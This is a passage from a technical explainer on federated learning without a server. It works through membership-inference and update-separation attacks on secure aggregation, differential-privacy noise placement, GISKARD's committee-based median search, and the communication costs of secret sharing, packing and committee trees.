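Settling the list of participants in advance prevents this within a round, but peers drop out and return over successive rounds. If the lists are public, each round's total gives one equation in the participants' values. Suppose A, B and C submit roughly 7, 5 and 4 every time. A round without C totals about 12, one without B about 11, and one without A about 9. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives about 14, which is twice A's value.

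Real updates change from round to round, so an attacker needs many rounds to average out the variation. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an easier attack, which recovers a few weighted sums of each peer's parameters rather than the whole update. A weighted sum of the total equals the total of the peers' weighted sums, so the same equations can separate the peers' sums. Membership inference (guessing whether a particular record was in the training data) was more accurate with this method than with separating the full updates.

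The equations are useless if everyone takes part in every round, because they all describe the same sum. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) relies on this for a group of pharmaceutical companies. A malicious company can learn that somebody trained on a particular example but not who, and the group relies on contracts to handle the remaining risk. Full participation is feasible for a few companies with reliable computers, but not for a network of phones.

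Networks in which neighbours average with each other have this problem within a single round. Secure aggregation within each group of neighbours doesn't prevent it, because the groups overlap and their sums share many of the same updates. The attack in *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) exploits the differences between such sums. The attacker needs to know enough about who is connected to whom, but not how much weight each update carries. If a committee publishes only one total for everyone, the attacker has no overlapping sums to compare in that round.

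### When somebody probes the finished model

The trained model can reveal whose records were in the training data even if nobody has seen any earlier result. If a hospital model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

A model usually fits its training examples a little better than new ones. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) tests for this with a simple attack. Several institutions jointly compute a compact description of the main patterns in their donors' immune cells. The attacker measures how much of a person's data the description fails to capture, and guesses that the person was a donor if that amount is small. Secure aggregation has no effect on this attack, because the attacker uses only the description that the institutions meant to release.

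An attacker can look at a classifier's confidence or the size of its errors, but neither is reliable by itself. In a genomics challenge run by NIST, the US standards agency, attackers could see only the probabilities that models assigned to four soybean seed colours. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an entry built by training seven different membership detectors and an eighth model to combine their outputs.

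Peers in a serverless system see much more than the finished model, because they receive a new version after every round. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, reports that tracking changes between these versions can show when examples with a certain property first appeared in the training data. It also notes that reconstructing examples from the combined model gets much harder as the number of peers and their batch sizes grow. Determining whether a particular example was in the training data is easier, because it requires only a yes-or-no answer.

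### How well other updates hide one update

In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) found that summing hundreds of updates does not hide each of them when the model has many parameters. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) nevertheless argues that the shared parameters do not reveal individual inputs because they combine many clients' updates.

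Suppose 1,000 other peers vote to raise or lower each parameter, and their votes are like coin flips. The net vote on one parameter then typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. A single peer can change it by only 2, by switching from −1 to +1, which is too little to notice against that variation. But an attacker can combine the evidence from every parameter. To test whether a peer submitted a certain list of votes or its exact opposite, the attacker compares the whole list with the published totals. Over *d* independent parameters, the signal grows in proportion to *d* and the random variation only in proportion to √*d*. With a million parameters, the two possibilities are 2/32 × 1,000, or about 63, standard deviations apart.

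Ngo and colleagues derive the same relationship for updates in general. With *n* other peers, the distance Δ between the two most distinguishable updates, measured in standard deviations, is at least

Δ ≥ 2√(*d*/*n*)

An attacker choosing between two possibilities one standard deviation apart still guesses wrong 31% of the time. Reducing Δ to 1 takes at least 4*d* peers, or four million for a model with a million parameters. Splitting the model into smaller pieces doesn't help, because an attacker can combine the information from all the pieces.

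In the experiments, 60 to 90 peers trained a single-layer network, and the attacker saw one sum, from the first round. The attacker simulated 25,000 updates to learn how the other peers' updates normally vary, then tried to tell which of two candidate updates one peer had submitted. On census records, with only 210 parameters, both of the attacker's error rates could be as low as 0.5% at the same time. Ngo and colleagues cite a standard by which error rates of 7% already count as no privacy. The attacker did even better on handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters. Increasing the number of peers from 60 to 90 made little difference.

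This test favored the attacker, which already had both candidates and used the most distinguishable pair it could find among thousands. Detecting one patient's record is harder, because removing it changes a hospital's update only slightly. The attack also doesn't reconstruct anything. However, it used only one round, and training may run for a thousand. Ngo and colleagues had a curious server in mind, but every peer in a serverless system receives the same sum.

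### Differential privacy

Removing this leak means changing the result itself. *Differential privacy* (DP) does so with random noise, and sets a limit on how much the published outcome can depend on any one participant. A randomised procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets *D* and *D*′ and any set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

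Touat and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if one contains all of a certain peer's data and the other contains none of it. The definition can also protect single records, in which case neighbours differ by one record.

If *ε* is small, any outcome is almost as likely without the peer as with it, so seeing the outcome helps an attacker little in working out whether the peer took part. Suppose the attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the peer did. If *δ* is zero, no outcome can raise this above 73% at *ε* = 1, or above 99.96% at *ε* = 7.8. A nonzero *δ* allows for rare outcomes that break these limits, and 10⁻⁵ is a common choice. The plain sums in the 2024 experiments did badly by this measure. For the census data, *δ* was above 0.1 even at *ε* = 7.

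The privacy loss adds up over rounds. Del Pozzo and colleagues therefore treat *ε* as a budget that has to last for the whole of training. Touat and colleagues keep their accounts in a related quantity, *ρ*, because it can simply be summed over all published numbers. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, *ρ* equals Δ²/2, where Δ is again the number of standard deviations between the two possibilities. The conversion is

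*ε* = *ρ* + 2√(*ρ* ln(1/*δ*))

For Gaussian noise, *ε* makes the protection look weaker than it is. With *δ* = 10⁻⁵, *ρ* = 1 gives an *ε* of about 7.8, but Δ is only 1.4, so an attacker who knew everything except whether the peer took part would still guess wrong 24% of the time.

### Where to add the noise

Imagine that 10,000 peers vote on one parameter, and that hiding a single vote takes noise with a standard deviation of 10.

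In *local* DP, each peer adds this noise to its own vote, so it doesn't have to trust anyone. The noise from 10,000 peers partly cancels in the total, leaving a standard deviation of 10 × √10,000 = 1,000. In *central* DP, a trusted server adds the noise once, to the total, which keeps the standard deviation at 10 but requires the server that a serverless system is meant to remove.

A committee can get close to the central result by adding the noise to the hidden total before opening it. Alternatively, each peer can add a small part of the noise to its update, so that the total contains the right amount. Del Pozzo and colleagues do this, which also ensures that no sum for a single cluster of clients becomes public without noise. The table assumes that up to 1,000 of the 10,000 peers and up to 24 of the 49 committee members are corrupt.

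| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation in the total | Who could see a vote without enough noise |
|---|---|---|
| Each peer, in full | 1,000 | Nobody |
| A trusted server | 10 | The server |
| Each peer, in part | 10.5 | More than *t* colluding committee members |
| The committee | 14 | More than *t* colluding committee members |

The last two values are slightly above 10 because corrupt participants know their own noise and can subtract it. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which all clients but one collude and can remove their own updates and noise. It concludes that noise from a server outside the coalition protects the remaining client better.

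Local noise has one lasting advantage: it still protects the updates if the committee turns out to be corrupt.

### Noise that no member knows

If one committee member drew the noise, it could subtract it later. In GISKARD, every member of the committee that opens the counts therefore draws a small random number, and the sum of these numbers is the noise. Up to *t* members may be corrupt, so the samples of the other *m* − *t* must be enough by themselves. If the total needs a variance of *σ*², each member draws from a distribution with variance

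*σ*²/(*m* − *t*)

Suppose the committee has five members, one of them possibly corrupt, and the target standard deviation is 10. Each member draws noise with a standard deviation of 5, so the sum of four honest members' noise has a standard deviation of √4 × 5 = 10. If the fifth member is also honest, the total has slightly more noise than it needs.

The members then have to combine their samples without showing them to each other:

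1. Each member draws a whole number within a fixed range, say −16 to 15. Suppose they draw 4, −7, 2, 5 and 0.
2. Each member writes its number in binary, counting from the bottom of the range. The number −7 is 9 steps above −16, so it becomes 01001. The member secret-shares each bit.
3. The committee checks every bit with the same test as for votes and replaces any malformed sample with zero.
4. The members convert the shared bits back into numbers, add them to the shared total and open only the result.

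The samples add up to 4, so a true count of 3 would come out as 7, which is impossible with five voters. This shows that a group this small can't hide one vote and still learn the outcome.

A corrupt member can't lower the noise below its target by submitting zero or nothing, because the honest members' samples are enough to reach the target. But the check only confirms that a sample lies within the range, not that the member drew it at random, so a corrupt member could submit 15 every time. Narrowing the range would limit this, but it would also cut off the tails of the honest members' noise, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

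A committee that counts votes under RSA could generate noise in the same way, because it already shares and checks bits.

### Why noise on each update helps attackers

The possible error of a robust rule grows with the spread among honest updates, and local noise increases that spread. With 25 of 100 peers corrupt, the counting median can be off by 1.73 standard deviations, which is about 2 if the honest values have a standard deviation of 1.15. If every honest peer adds noise with a standard deviation of 10, the spread rises to about 10 and the possible error to about 17.

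Adding more peers would not solve this problem. The noise in honest updates is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages out in a large group. But corrupt peers all push in the same direction, and the noise in honest updates makes their extreme values look ordinary. If corrupt peers make up the same share of a larger group, they can cause just as much error.

Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023 that this conflict limits how private, robust and accurate distributed learning can be at once. In practice, according to Touat and colleagues, robust aggregation produces a much less accurate model when local noise is strong enough to give meaningful privacy. Adding the noise after aggregation avoids most of this loss of accuracy, because the aggregation rule works on the original updates. Some conflict remains, because noise in a count still has the same effect as some extra corrupt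 votes.

#### GISKARD's test

Touat and colleagues compared the two approaches on handwritten characters with 11,850 peers, 24% of them malicious. GISKARD added noise to its counts. In the other systems, each peer added noise to its update, and either a median or CAF, a stronger filtering rule, combined the updates. GISKARD was the most accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations of four attacks and three privacy levels.

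At *ε* = 100, the gap was largest under Fall of Empires, an attack that pushes against the honest average. GISKARD reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for CAF and 10% for the median with local noise. Without noise, CAF withstood the same attack far better than GISKARD's median when the data were very uneven, so where the noise is added can matter more than the choice of rule.

But *ε* = 100 is almost worthless as a privacy guarantee. It allows an outcome to be e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times as likely with a peer's data as without it. Even by the more generous measure for Gaussian noise, the results with and without that data can be ten standard deviations apart, and an attacker who knew everything else would wrongly guess whether the data was included about once in five million attempts.

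The results at *ε* = 10 are more informative about useful privacy. At that setting, such an attacker would be wrong 19% of the time. When the malicious peers flipped the signs of their updates, GISKARD stayed near 91%, about 56 percentage points ahead of both systems with local noise. But sign flipping is a much cruder attack than Fall of Empires. Touat and colleagues also emulated the noise in ordinary software instead of running it under MPC. All the attacks came through the updates, and none used corrupt committee members to bias the noise.

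### The price of every parameter

GISKARD publishes one noisy count for each question about each parameter in each round. If training takes *T* rounds and the model has *d* parameters, with *N* questions per parameter, the number of counts is

*K* = *T* × *d* × *N*

In the worst case, a peer's presence changes every one of them by 1. To keep the total privacy loss at *ρ*, each count needs noise with variance *K*/(2*ρ*). With a probability of at least 1 − *β*, none of the *K* noise values is then larger than

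*η* = √(*K* ln(2*K*/*β*)/*ρ*)

Touat and colleagues call this the *rank error*. It is how many places the search's result could be from the true median when all the peers are ordered by value.

For a very small model with 1,000 parameters, trained for 100 rounds with 10 questions per parameter in each round, *K* is one million. With *ρ* = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 707. With *β* = 0.01, the logarithm is ln(2 × 10⁸) = 19.1, so the rank error is at most 1,000 × √19.1, or about 4,400 peers.

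In a network of 1,000 peers, the counts would be mostly noise. With 10,000 peers, the search could miss the median by 4,400 places, which is almost the whole distance to the end of the line. With a million peers, the same error would hardly matter, because it is less than half a per cent of the network.

Larger models and longer training need far more peers. In the table, *ρ* is fixed at 1, *β* at 0.01 and the number of questions at 10.

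| Parameters | Rounds | Standard deviation of the noise in each count | Bound on the rank error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 707 | 4,400 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 7,100 | 49,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 22,000 | 161,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 71,000 | 532,000 |

In the last row, the bound is more than half the peers in a network of one million, so there is no robustness guarantee even if no peer is corrupt.

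The bound is cautious because it covers the worst of all *K* counts, while the typical error is several times smaller and varies in direction from round to round. At *ε* = 10, a model with 1,000 parameters trained for 100 rounds would have a rank error of up to 3,500. Subtracting that from half of 11,850 peers leaves a tolerance of about 2,400 corrupt peers, fewer than the 2,844 in GISKARD's own test. A larger model trained for as long would have an even lower tolerance, yet accuracy in the test held up under sign flipping. It is reasonable to expect usable models somewhat beyond the theorem's range, but there is no guarantee against a cleverer attack.

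The growth with *d* also occurs when a committee averages updates after limiting the length of each one, because a fixed length spread over more parameters leaves less for each, while the noise each parameter needs stays the same. The counting median's ten questions make the noise about three times larger than one question would. RSA uses only one question per parameter in each round, but it needs many more rounds. Developers can also reduce the noise by training only a small part of a large model, since parameters that stay fixed need none.

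#### Corrupt members who choose their noise

Corrupt members of the committee that opens the counts can do more damage than the random noise. Touat and colleagues subtract a second term, *t* times *B*, from the number of corrupt peers that GISKARD can tolerate. *B* is the limit on each member's noise sample.

With 10% corrupt peers, GISKARD's rule requires a committee of 265 members, up to 66 of whom may be corrupt. For the 1,000-parameter model, each member's noise has a standard deviation of about 50. The noise limit *B* must be a power of two and large enough that honest samples almost never reach it, so *B* is 512. If all 66 corrupt members submit the largest permitted value, they shift every count by almost 34,000. This shift is nearly eight times the rank error from honest noise, and the corrupt members can choose its direction.

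The draw will rarely select that many. On average, 26 or 27 members would be corrupt, but they could still shift each count by more than 13,000, as much as 13,000 extra corrupt voters could. GISKARD keeps the same committees throughout training, so the corrupt members could do this in every round. The effect would be small in a network of a million peers, but in one of 11,850 they could decide every count. Forcing members to draw their noise honestly would remove this weakness, for example by combining random bits from several members so that no one could choose a sample.

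#### Protecting patients instead of hospitals

Twenty hospitals can't use noise that hides a whole hospital, because a standard deviation of 707 would swamp a count that can't exceed 20. Such noise would also serve little purpose if everyone knows which hospitals take part. The hospitals need to protect individual patients.

Counting votes is a poor way to do that, because one unusual patient could in principle change a hospital's vote on every parameter, so the noise would have to be as large as before. Averaging works better if each hospital limits every patient's influence during its own training. The private models in the NIST challenge did this with DP-SGD, which clips the gradient from each training example to a maximum length and then adds noise. In a batch of 1,000 patients, no patient can then shift the average gradient by more than a thousandth of that length, so a hospital with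 large batches can add fairly little noise to its update.

This noise still widens the spread among updates that a robust rule has to tolerate, though by much less than noise that hides a whole hospital. It doesn't protect facts about the hospital itself, such as its mix of diagnoses. To keep those private, each hospital depends on the committee and on how well the other nineteen updates hide its own.

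## What a committee costs, and dividing the work among many

A peer that trusts a server sends it one vector of *d* numbers per round. A peer that relies on a committee has to send a vector of the same length to every member, because each share takes up as much space as the number it hides. With *m* members, *n* peers and *b* bytes per number,

- a peer sends *m* × *d* × *b* bytes
- a member receives *n* × *d* × *b* bytes

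A larger committee means more work for every peer, while a larger network means more work only for the members.

### The traffic of one round

With 100,000 parameters, 1,000 peers, a committee of 46 and 8-byte numbers, one vector of shares takes up 800 kB. If the peers submit sign votes, as in RSA, each peer sends 46 × 0.8 = 36.8 MB per round and each committee member receives 800 MB, before any compression. Without secret sharing, a peer's votes would fit into 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kB. Sharing turns each one-bit vote into 46 numbers of 64 bits, so the upload is 2,944 times larger.

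Box clipping needs 32 times as much traffic as voting, because each peer shares the 32 bits of every number separately so that the committee can check them. Each peer sends 1.18 GB and each committee member receives 25.6 GB. Franzese and colleagues point out that using fewer bits would make the protocol faster but increase the rounding error. A peer could also share each number whole and prove that its update is short, as in Armadillo. The traffic would then be much closer to that of voting, apart from the extra data for the proof.

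Mehmood and colleagues assume that a phone on a 5G network uploads at 2 MB/s and downloads at 20 MB/s. At those speeds, a peer needs 18 seconds to send its votes, and a committee member needs 40 seconds to receive everyone's. With box clipping, sending takes 10 minutes and receiving takes 21.

The committee also has to send the result back to the peers. If every member sends all 100,000 totals to all 1,000 peers as 8-byte numbers, it uploads another 800 MB, which takes almost seven minutes on the same phone. A count of up to 1,000 votes fits into 10 bits, so using 10-bit numbers cuts the upload to 125 MB. Each peer needs only one full copy of the result, plus a short hash from each of the other members to confirm it. If the members divide the full copies among themselves, each sends about 22 of them, or less than 3 MB.

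In 1,000 rounds of voting, each peer uploads 36.8 GB of shares. If the peers draw a new committee every round, each peer also serves on about 46 committees and downloads 800 MB each time, or about 36.8 GB in total. With a permanent committee, each of the 46 members would download 800 GB, and the other peers would download only results.

### What verification adds

These figures cover plain shares. Verifiable secret sharing can require far more communication, depending on how the members verify. In the BGW version, which works for a committee of 46 with up to 15 corrupt members, a peer sends each member a row and a column of 16 numbers each for every vote, or 32 numbers instead of one. For every vote of every peer, each member also sends two numbers to each of the other 45 as a cross-check. Each member therefore sends 90 × 800 MB, or 72 GB, in each round, even if nobody cheats.

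Random weights can avoid most of this work, as they do when the committee checks votes. The peer shares one extra random number as a mask. The members multiply the peer's 100,000 shared votes by random weights, sum the results, add the mask and open the total. If the opened shares lie on a polynomial of degree *t*, the original shares almost certainly do too. One opening per peer then replaces 100,000 comparisons between each pair of members. The members need the slower method only when the check fails and they have to find out who cheated.

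The choice of method matters more than anything else in this section. Receiving a vote takes a member 8 bytes, and cross-checking it using BGW takes about 720. Testing whether the vote is 0 or 1 with a full BGW multiplication takes even more.

### Sending seeds instead of shares

Franzese and colleagues reduce traffic with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long list of numbers that look random. They don't describe the details, but in the usual method the peer chooses *t* of the shares at random and calculates the others from those and the secret. This works because a secret and any *t* shares determine the whole polynomial.

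In the first example of secret sharing, a peer hid the number 7 by choosing the slope 3, which gave the shares 10, 13 and 16. It could instead have picked the first share at random. If it picks 10, the line has to pass through 7 at zero and 10 at one, so the other two shares are again 13 and 16. For 100,000 parameters, the peer sends member 1 a seed of a few dozen bytes, which both expand into the same 100,000 shares, and it sends full vectors only to the other members.

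With 46 members and *t* = 22, a peer sends 22 seeds and 24 full vectors. Its upload for sign votes falls from 36.8 MB to 19.2 MB. If different peers send their seeds to different members, each member's download also falls by almost half, to about 417 MB.

Seeds save more when *t* is high. If the sharing has to withstand 45 corrupt members out of 46, the peer sends 45 seeds and a single full vector, but then the result can't be recovered if even one member is absent.

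### Packing several values into one share

Packing saves much more than seeds, and it works best when *t* is low. An ordinary sharing polynomial holds one secret, its value at zero. Sun and colleagues describe *packed secret sharing*, in which a polynomial takes a different secret value at each of several public points. To hold *ℓ* secrets and reveal nothing to *t* colluding members, the polynomial needs degree *t* + *ℓ* − 1, so recovering the secrets takes *t* + *ℓ* shares.

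Suppose a peer votes 1 on one parameter and 0 on another. It wants to put the first vote at zero and the second at −1, with protection against one corrupt member. It picks a random curve that takes those two values, such as 1 + 3*z* + 2*z*². A second peer votes 1 on both parameters and picks 1 + 4*z* + 4*z*². The four members receive these shares, modulo 101:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
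|---|---|---|---|---|
| First peer | 6 | 15 | 28 | 45 |
| Second peer | 9 | 25 | 49 | 81 |
| Total | 15 | 40 | 77 | 25 |

The totals lie on the polynomial 2 + 7*z* + 6*z*². It equals 2 at *z* = 0 and 2 − 7 + 6 = 1 at *z* = −1, so the first parameter got two votes and the second got one. Each committee member received one number from each peer instead of two.

However, the members now need three shares instead of two to recover the result, and they can no longer correct errors. Two different parabolas can agree at two points, so two valid sets of four shares may differ in only two places. If one member lies, the others notice but can't tell who it was. With one vote per sharing, four members could find and discard a false total.

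#### What packing costs in tolerance

Assume the members can recognise false shares, for example by authentication tags. The honest members then have to supply all *t* + *ℓ* shares, and there are at least *m* − *t* of them. The number of values per share can therefore be at most

*ℓ* = *m* − 2*t*

Packing requires more than a bare honest majority. A committee that tolerates only a quarter or a third of its members being corrupt has plenty of room for packing, but it has to be larger. The table compares three committees, each large enough to keep the failure probability below 2⁻⁴⁰ when 10% of peers are corrupt. The traffic is for 100,000 votes from each of 1,000 peers, without seeds or verification.

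| Members | Corrupt members tolerated | Values per share | A peer sends | A member receives | Chance of too many corrupt members if 20% of peers are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 24 | 1 | 39.2 MB | 800 MB | 1 in 770,000 |
| 124 | 41 | 42 | 2.4 MB | 19 MB | 1 in 4,800 |
| 265 | 66 | 133 | 1.6 MB | 6 MB | 1 in 47 |

The largest committee needs the least traffic. A peer sends 25 times less data to it than to a committee of 49, and each member receives 133 times less. All three committees are safe if the estimated corrupt share of 10% is right. But the last column shows that if the true share is 20%, the committee of 265 will fail about 20 times in 1,000 rounds, while the committee of 49 will probably never fail. A group that can't estimate the corrupt share well should be cautious about packing.

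The checks also limit packing. Testing packed votes by multiplying them doubles the degree of the polynomial, so the members need 2(*t* + *ℓ* − 1) + 1 honest shares. The committee of 265 can then pack only 34 values per share, and the committee of 124 only one. Members can still add packed values on their own, but Sun and colleagues note that they can multiply by a public constant on their own only if it is the same for every value in the share. Giving each vote its own random weight, as the batched check does, therefore takes extra work. Designers of packed protocols have to plan the data layout around such restrictions.

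Mehmood and colleagues measured the other side of this trade-off in DisAgg, where a server collects the totals. With 10,000 peers and 10,000 parameters, enlarging the committee from 220 members to 551 let each share hold 305 values instead of 100, so each member's download fell from 16 MB to 5.2 MB. But every peer calculated more shares and the server combined more, so DisAgg went from being 3 times as fast as OPA, the earlier protocol, to 1.18 times as fast.

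### The 2023 timings

Franzese and colleagues measured the processor time a committee member needs to process the shares. With 100,000 parameters and 1,000 peers, sign votes took roughly 46 seconds per round. Box clipping was about 30 times slower and FLTrust about 6 times slower. The table lists these times alongside each rule's traffic, again for plain shares without seeds or packing.

| Rule | Bits per parameter | Members | A peer sends | A member receives | Processor time per member |
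|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign votes (RSA) | 1 | 46 | 36.8 MB | 800 MB | 46 seconds |
| FLTrust | 16 | 121 | About 1.6 GB | About 13 GB | About 5 minutes |
| Box clipping | 32 | 46 | 1.18 GB | 25.6 GB | About 23 minutes |

These times cover only the calculations that one member does by itself. Franzese and colleagues measured them by running a program on an Amazon cloud server and averaging three trials. A complete round would also include exchanging shares with other members and waiting for them, and a phone would compute more slowly than the server. On the 5G link assumed above, receiving the votes would take about as long as processing them, so even a fast member would need more than the 46 seconds unless it did both at once.

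In tests with up to 5,000 peers, the measured times grew in proportion to the number of parameters and the number of peers. On that basis, a model with a million parameters would take about eight minutes per round with sign votes, or more than five days of processor time over 1,000 rounds.

Franzese and colleagues also multiplied the processor time per round by the number of rounds each rule needed. RSA took the longest overall because its slow convergence outweighed its fast rounds. It would probably still be slower than box clipping if network time were included, since box clipping needs 32 times as much traffic per round as RSA and about 30 times as much processor time.

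### When the network outgrows one committee

If one committee served a million peers, each member would have to download 800 GB of votes per round. Processing them at the speed measured in 2023 would take almost 13 hours.

The simplest remedy is to use only a sample of the peers in each round. Franzese and colleagues suggest that the peers pick this sample at random by a joint coin flip. If 1,000 of the million peers take part, the committee's work is the same as in a network of 1,000. The protocol stays secure as long as all honest peers agree on who is in the sample. Federated learning with a server usually samples participants too, so for plain training there is little reason to collect a million updates at once.

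Differential privacy adds noise that can overwhelm the aggregate when few peers contribute, so a private system may need far more peers per round than a single committee can serve.

The alternative is to divide the work among many committees. In NOMAI, the server combines their results. Without a server, the committees have to combine the results themselves and keep the partial results hidden until the end. A partial count from a few hundred peers would contain no noise and would reveal more about each peer than a count from the whole network.

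### Giskard's tree

Touat and colleagues arrange the committees in a tree, with the peers as leaves. Each base committee serves a small group of peers, several base committees report to a committee above them, and so on up to a single root committee. A peer may sit on committees at several levels, but on at most one committee per level.

Each question in GISKARD's search for the median takes four steps:

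1. Every peer compares its values with the public pivots and secret-shares its answers with its base committee, which checks them and adds them up.
2. Each committee re-shares its totals with the committee above it, which adds up the totals from all the committees below. This repeats until the root committee holds shares of the count for the whole network.
3. The root committee adds noise to the shared count and opens it.
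4. The root committee works out the next pivot and sends it down the tree.

For example, suppose one base committee has counted 3 votes and re-shares this total with the root using the line 3 + 6*z*, so the root's first three members receive 9, 15 and 21. Another base committee has counted 2 votes and uses 2 + 5*z*, so the same members receive 7, 12 and 17. Each member adds its two shares, giving 16, 27 and 38. These lie on the line 5 + 11*z*, so the members hold shares of the total, 5, though none of them has seen the 3 or the 2.

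#### Catching a member who passes on a false share

A corrupt member of a base committee could re-share a number other than the share it holds. The committee above can find the error without opening any of the shares.

In the worked round, the four members held the totals 27, 51, 75 and 99. These lie on a line, so the first minus twice the second plus the third is zero, as is the second minus twice the third plus the fourth. Both expressions use only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the parent committee can calculate them on the re-shared values. It then opens only the two results.

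If every member was honest, both expressions are zero and reveal nothing. Suppose member 3 re-shares 80 instead of 75. The first expression is then 27 − 102 + 80 = 5 and the second is 51 − 160 + 99 = −10. No error by any other single member could produce this pair. An error by member 1, for example, would leave the second expression at zero. The parent committee therefore knows that member 3 added 5 and can subtract it. A larger committee uses more expressions and can correct several errors at once.

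On the way down, each member of a committee sends the new pivot to every member of the committees below it. Each recipient accepts the value that more than a quarter of the senders report. Fewer than a quarter of each committee is corrupt, so at least one of the senders reporting that value is honest.

#### Which rules fit a tree

A rule can work in a tree only if the committees can compute it from a few rounds of small totals that they can merge, though the rule itself need not be a sum. Touat and colleagues also require that the committees can check each contribution easily and that the calculation consists mostly of additions. RSA's sign votes meet all three conditions. Krum fails because the committees would have to select among distances between peers in different parts of the tree.

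### One committee, a tree or everyone

To check one answer with a BGW multiplication, each member exchanges an amount of data that grows with *m*², because every member deals out a verifiable sharing of its own product. The three layouts differ in how many answers each committee has to check. The table shows how the amount of data grows in each layout, for one question about one parameter.

| Layout | Cost per party | Total cost | Rounds of messages |
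|---|---|---|---|
| All peers compute together | *n*³ | *n*⁴ | Constant |
| One committee | *n* × *m*² | *n* × *m*³ | Constant |
| Tree of committees | *m*³ | *n* × *m*³ | Grows with log *n* |

A single committee checks all *n* answers, but in the tree, each base committee serves only about as many peers as it has members. Each member's work therefore depends on *n* only through the committee size, which grows with the logarithm of *n*.

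These formulas follow from the component costs in Touat and colleagues' appendix. Their summary gives lower powers for the all-peer layout, *n*² per party and *n*³ in total, but these don't match their modelled figures. When the network grows a thousandfold, from 1,000 peers to a million, the modelled cost per party in that layout rises by a factor of a billion, the cube of the growth in peers. Their summary also gives a slightly lower total for one committee than the table here.

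The tree spreads the traffic so that no single party has to handle most of it, but it doesn't reduce the total. In the model, total traffic is somewhat higher than with one committee, because the committees also have to re-share their totals. They must also be larger, since thousands of draws all have to succeed instead of one.

The extra rounds add delay. In a tree with ten levels, each question takes ten steps up and ten steps down, so ten questions take 200 steps. If each message takes half a second, the total is 100 seconds, not counting the messages that members exchange within each committee.

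### What the modelled costs mean

Touat and colleagues implemented the building blocks of GISKARD and calculated the traffic by counting the numbers that each would send and receive. They did not run the whole system over a network. With 10% of peers corrupt, the busiest party in the tree would handle 392 GB in a network of 1,000 peers and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. This thousandfold increase in peers therefore raises the busiest party's traffic about fivefold in the tree, compared with about 572-fold with a single committee.

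The tree saves the most when few peers are corrupt. The following figures show the modeled load on the busiest party at a million peers. The single-committee figure at 10% is an estimate from the published breakdown.

| Corrupt peers | One committee | Tree | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not stated | Not stated | 722-fold |
| 5% | 45.3 TB | 146 GB | 310-fold |
| 10% | About 260 TB | 1.99 TB | About 130-fold |
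| 20% | 44.4 PB | 3.09 PB | 14-fold |

At 1,000 peers and 10% corruption, the tree saves very little. It needs 392 GB, compared with roughly 450 GB for a single committee, according to the same breakdown.

#### The unit

All these figures are for finding the median of a single number with ten questions. The appendix gives figures per parameter and per question, and the protocol repeats every check and noise sample for each parameter. Handling the parameters in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce traffic, so traffic is proportional to the number of parameters, *d*.

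For a model with 100,000 parameters, the busiest party would have to handle 39 petabytes per round in a network of 1,000 peers and 199 petabytes in a network of a million. At one gigabit per second, the connection speed Touat and colleagues assume when they estimate running times, one round would take about 10 years in the smaller network and 50 in the larger one. Even a model with 1,000 parameters would take over a month per round with 1,000 peers.

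The running times in the paper are also for a single parameter. Touat and colleagues report that GISKARD takes minutes to hours, and sending 1.99 TB at one gigabit per second takes 4.4 hours. The comparison between layouts is informative, and the protocol scales to millions of parties as the paper claims, but as modelled it is far from able to train a neural network, which has many parameters.

The comparison also assumes that nobody raises a complaint while the members verify shares. Each complaint forces the members to broadcast data to one another. In the worst case, the limit on each party's traffic rises from the cube of log *n* to its fifth power. Corrupt members could complain just to slow everyone down.

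#### Where the traffic comes from

Noise accounts for 89.5% of the busiest party's traffic in the tree at a million peers and 10% corruption. The root committee has to check every bit of every member's noise sample with a BGW multiplication. For a committee of *m* members, the number of bits grows with *m* and the traffic for each check with *m*², so the total grows with *m*³. Raising the corrupt share from 10% to 20% makes the committees roughly 12 times larger, which makes the traffic about 1,550 times larger.

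Leaving out the noise would remove differential privacy and still leave about 210 GB per parameter. Most of that comes from verifying and multiplying shares with the BGW method. Touat and colleagues plan to look for proofs that need less interaction, and the batched checks that Franzese and colleagues use for votes are one candidate.

By a rough calculation, a tree of committees could greatly reduce the data each member receives. Suppose a million peers submit sign votes on 100,000 parameters to a tree whose committees each have 350 members, about the size needed at 10% corruption. Counting only plain shares of 8 bytes, as in the first example, each peer sends 350 × 0.8 MB = 280 MB to its base committee. If that committee serves 350 peers, each member also receives 280 MB, and a member higher up with two committees below it receives 560 MB. If a single committee of 49 served all the peers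 instead, each member would receive 800 GB.

In return, every peer has to upload 280 MB instead of 39 MB, and the votes alone produce about 280 TB of traffic across the network instead of 39 TB. Packing could reduce both figures. Sun and colleagues' method re-shares packed values in a single round of messages and could also work between committees, but it assumes that members follow the protocol. A working system would also need checks that they do, and nobody has yet shown that a tree can provide these checks without overloading ordinary peers.
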